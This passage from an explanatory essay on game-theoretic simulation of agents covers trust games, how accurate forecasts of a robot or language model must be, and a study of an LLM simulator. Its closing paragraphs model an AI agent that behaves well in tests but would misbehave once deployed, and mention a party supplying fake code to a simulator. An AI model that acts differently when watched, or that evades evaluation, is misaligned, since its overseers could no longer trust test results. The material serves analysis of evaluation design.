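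Simulation helps again if Alice can trust Bob partially and the robot doesn't know how much she trusts him. Suppose that under partial trust, each side earns $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses $25,000 to Bob if it defects. Alice then switches from full to partial trust if the robot cooperates less than 88.2% (75/85) of the time, and Bob wants to avoid that switch. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time and sometimes one that always defects. Alice either simulates the robot or gives partial trust without simulating. If simulation costs $2,000, these payoffs imply that Bob sends the defecting robot 8% of the time, Alice simulates about 31% of the time, and Bob earns about $17,200 and Alice about $3,400.

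Unpredictable randomness can even be useful. A randomly generated password stays secret from a simulator who learns only probabilities, so the joint business becomes possible again. This kind of simulation can also help when players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. It is again computationally hard to determine whether it helps in an arbitrary game.

### Applying the model to a language model

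The version of the theory that applies to a language model depends mainly on whether the simulator can replay the model exactly. If she can, she learns its action, as in the original paper; otherwise, she can only rerun it and estimate its probabilities. With $100,000 at stake, the model's randomness is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of running it. Telling a model that cooperates 83% of the time from one that cooperates 88% of the time takes roughly 200 runs, which would cost about $28 at the $0.14 per run assumed earlier.

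The negative result may also apply to many agents, because a language model usually reads an offer before it responds. But the result assumes that someone has chosen the agent's probabilities strategically, which is unlikely for an ordinary purchasing agent.

Neither of the two papers covers forecasts that are sometimes wrong. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues mention related models that come closer, such as "games with espionage", where a player pays for an unreliable signal about the other's move, and "oracle games", where paying more increases the chance of learning it. The following calculation is therefore an inference from the original trust game, not a published result. Suppose Alice's forecast is right with probability a, whatever Bobble has chosen, and she trusts Bobble only if the forecast is that it will cooperate. If she always simulates, Bobble earns 25a by cooperating and 150(1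 − a) by defecting. Cooperation pays only if

a ≥ 150/175 = 85.7%

Below that accuracy, Bobble defects even if Alice checks every time, so she walks out however cheap the simulation is. At a cost of $7,000, the equilibria with simulation are:

| Accuracy of the forecast | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 7.0% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
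| 95% | 88% | 8.6% | $14,300 | $23,900 |
| 90% | 94% | 10.3% | $12,200 | $22,600 |
| Below 85.7% | None exists | – | – | – |

The seller in the adversarial offer needs to be right only two-thirds of the time, because her buyer doesn't adjust to her mistakes. Bobble does adjust to Alice's mistakes, so she needs to be more accurate than the seller, and the accuracy she needs rises with the amount Bobble could steal. If that amount were ten times as large, her forecasts would have to be right 98.4% of the time. Even the 75% accuracy that Xu and colleagues' small models reached on some tool calls would be too low to support cooperation in this game.

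The simulator may be a language model too, and it may not play the best response to its own forecast. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options without writing any reasoning, on 210 small games. When asked separately what a rational opponent would do, Jev was right 90% of the time. But in games where the action with the highest average payoff was the wrong one, it chose correctly only 33% of the time, about the same as chance. It seemed to play as if its opponent chose at random. When its own forecast was included in the prompt for a second call, it chose correctly 94% of the time. A system built on such a model would need to get the forecast first and then include it in the prompt for the decision.

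The theory also requires that the target can't tell a simulation from the real interaction, or at least can't act on the difference. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to become harder to ensure as AI systems become more capable. They warn that the other party could supply fake code, or share its real code and then change it.

If the target can't tell a test from deployment, repeated tests can make it behave better. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models an agent that is deployed only if it behaves well in every simulation. Suppose that after deployment the agent earns 1 for behaving well or 5 for misbehaving, and that it earns nothing if it misbehaves in a test. Since it can't tell which situation it is in, it must behave well with the same probability each time. With one test, it does best by behaving well 62.5% of the time. This rises to 83% with two tests, 94% with three,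 and 100% with four or more.
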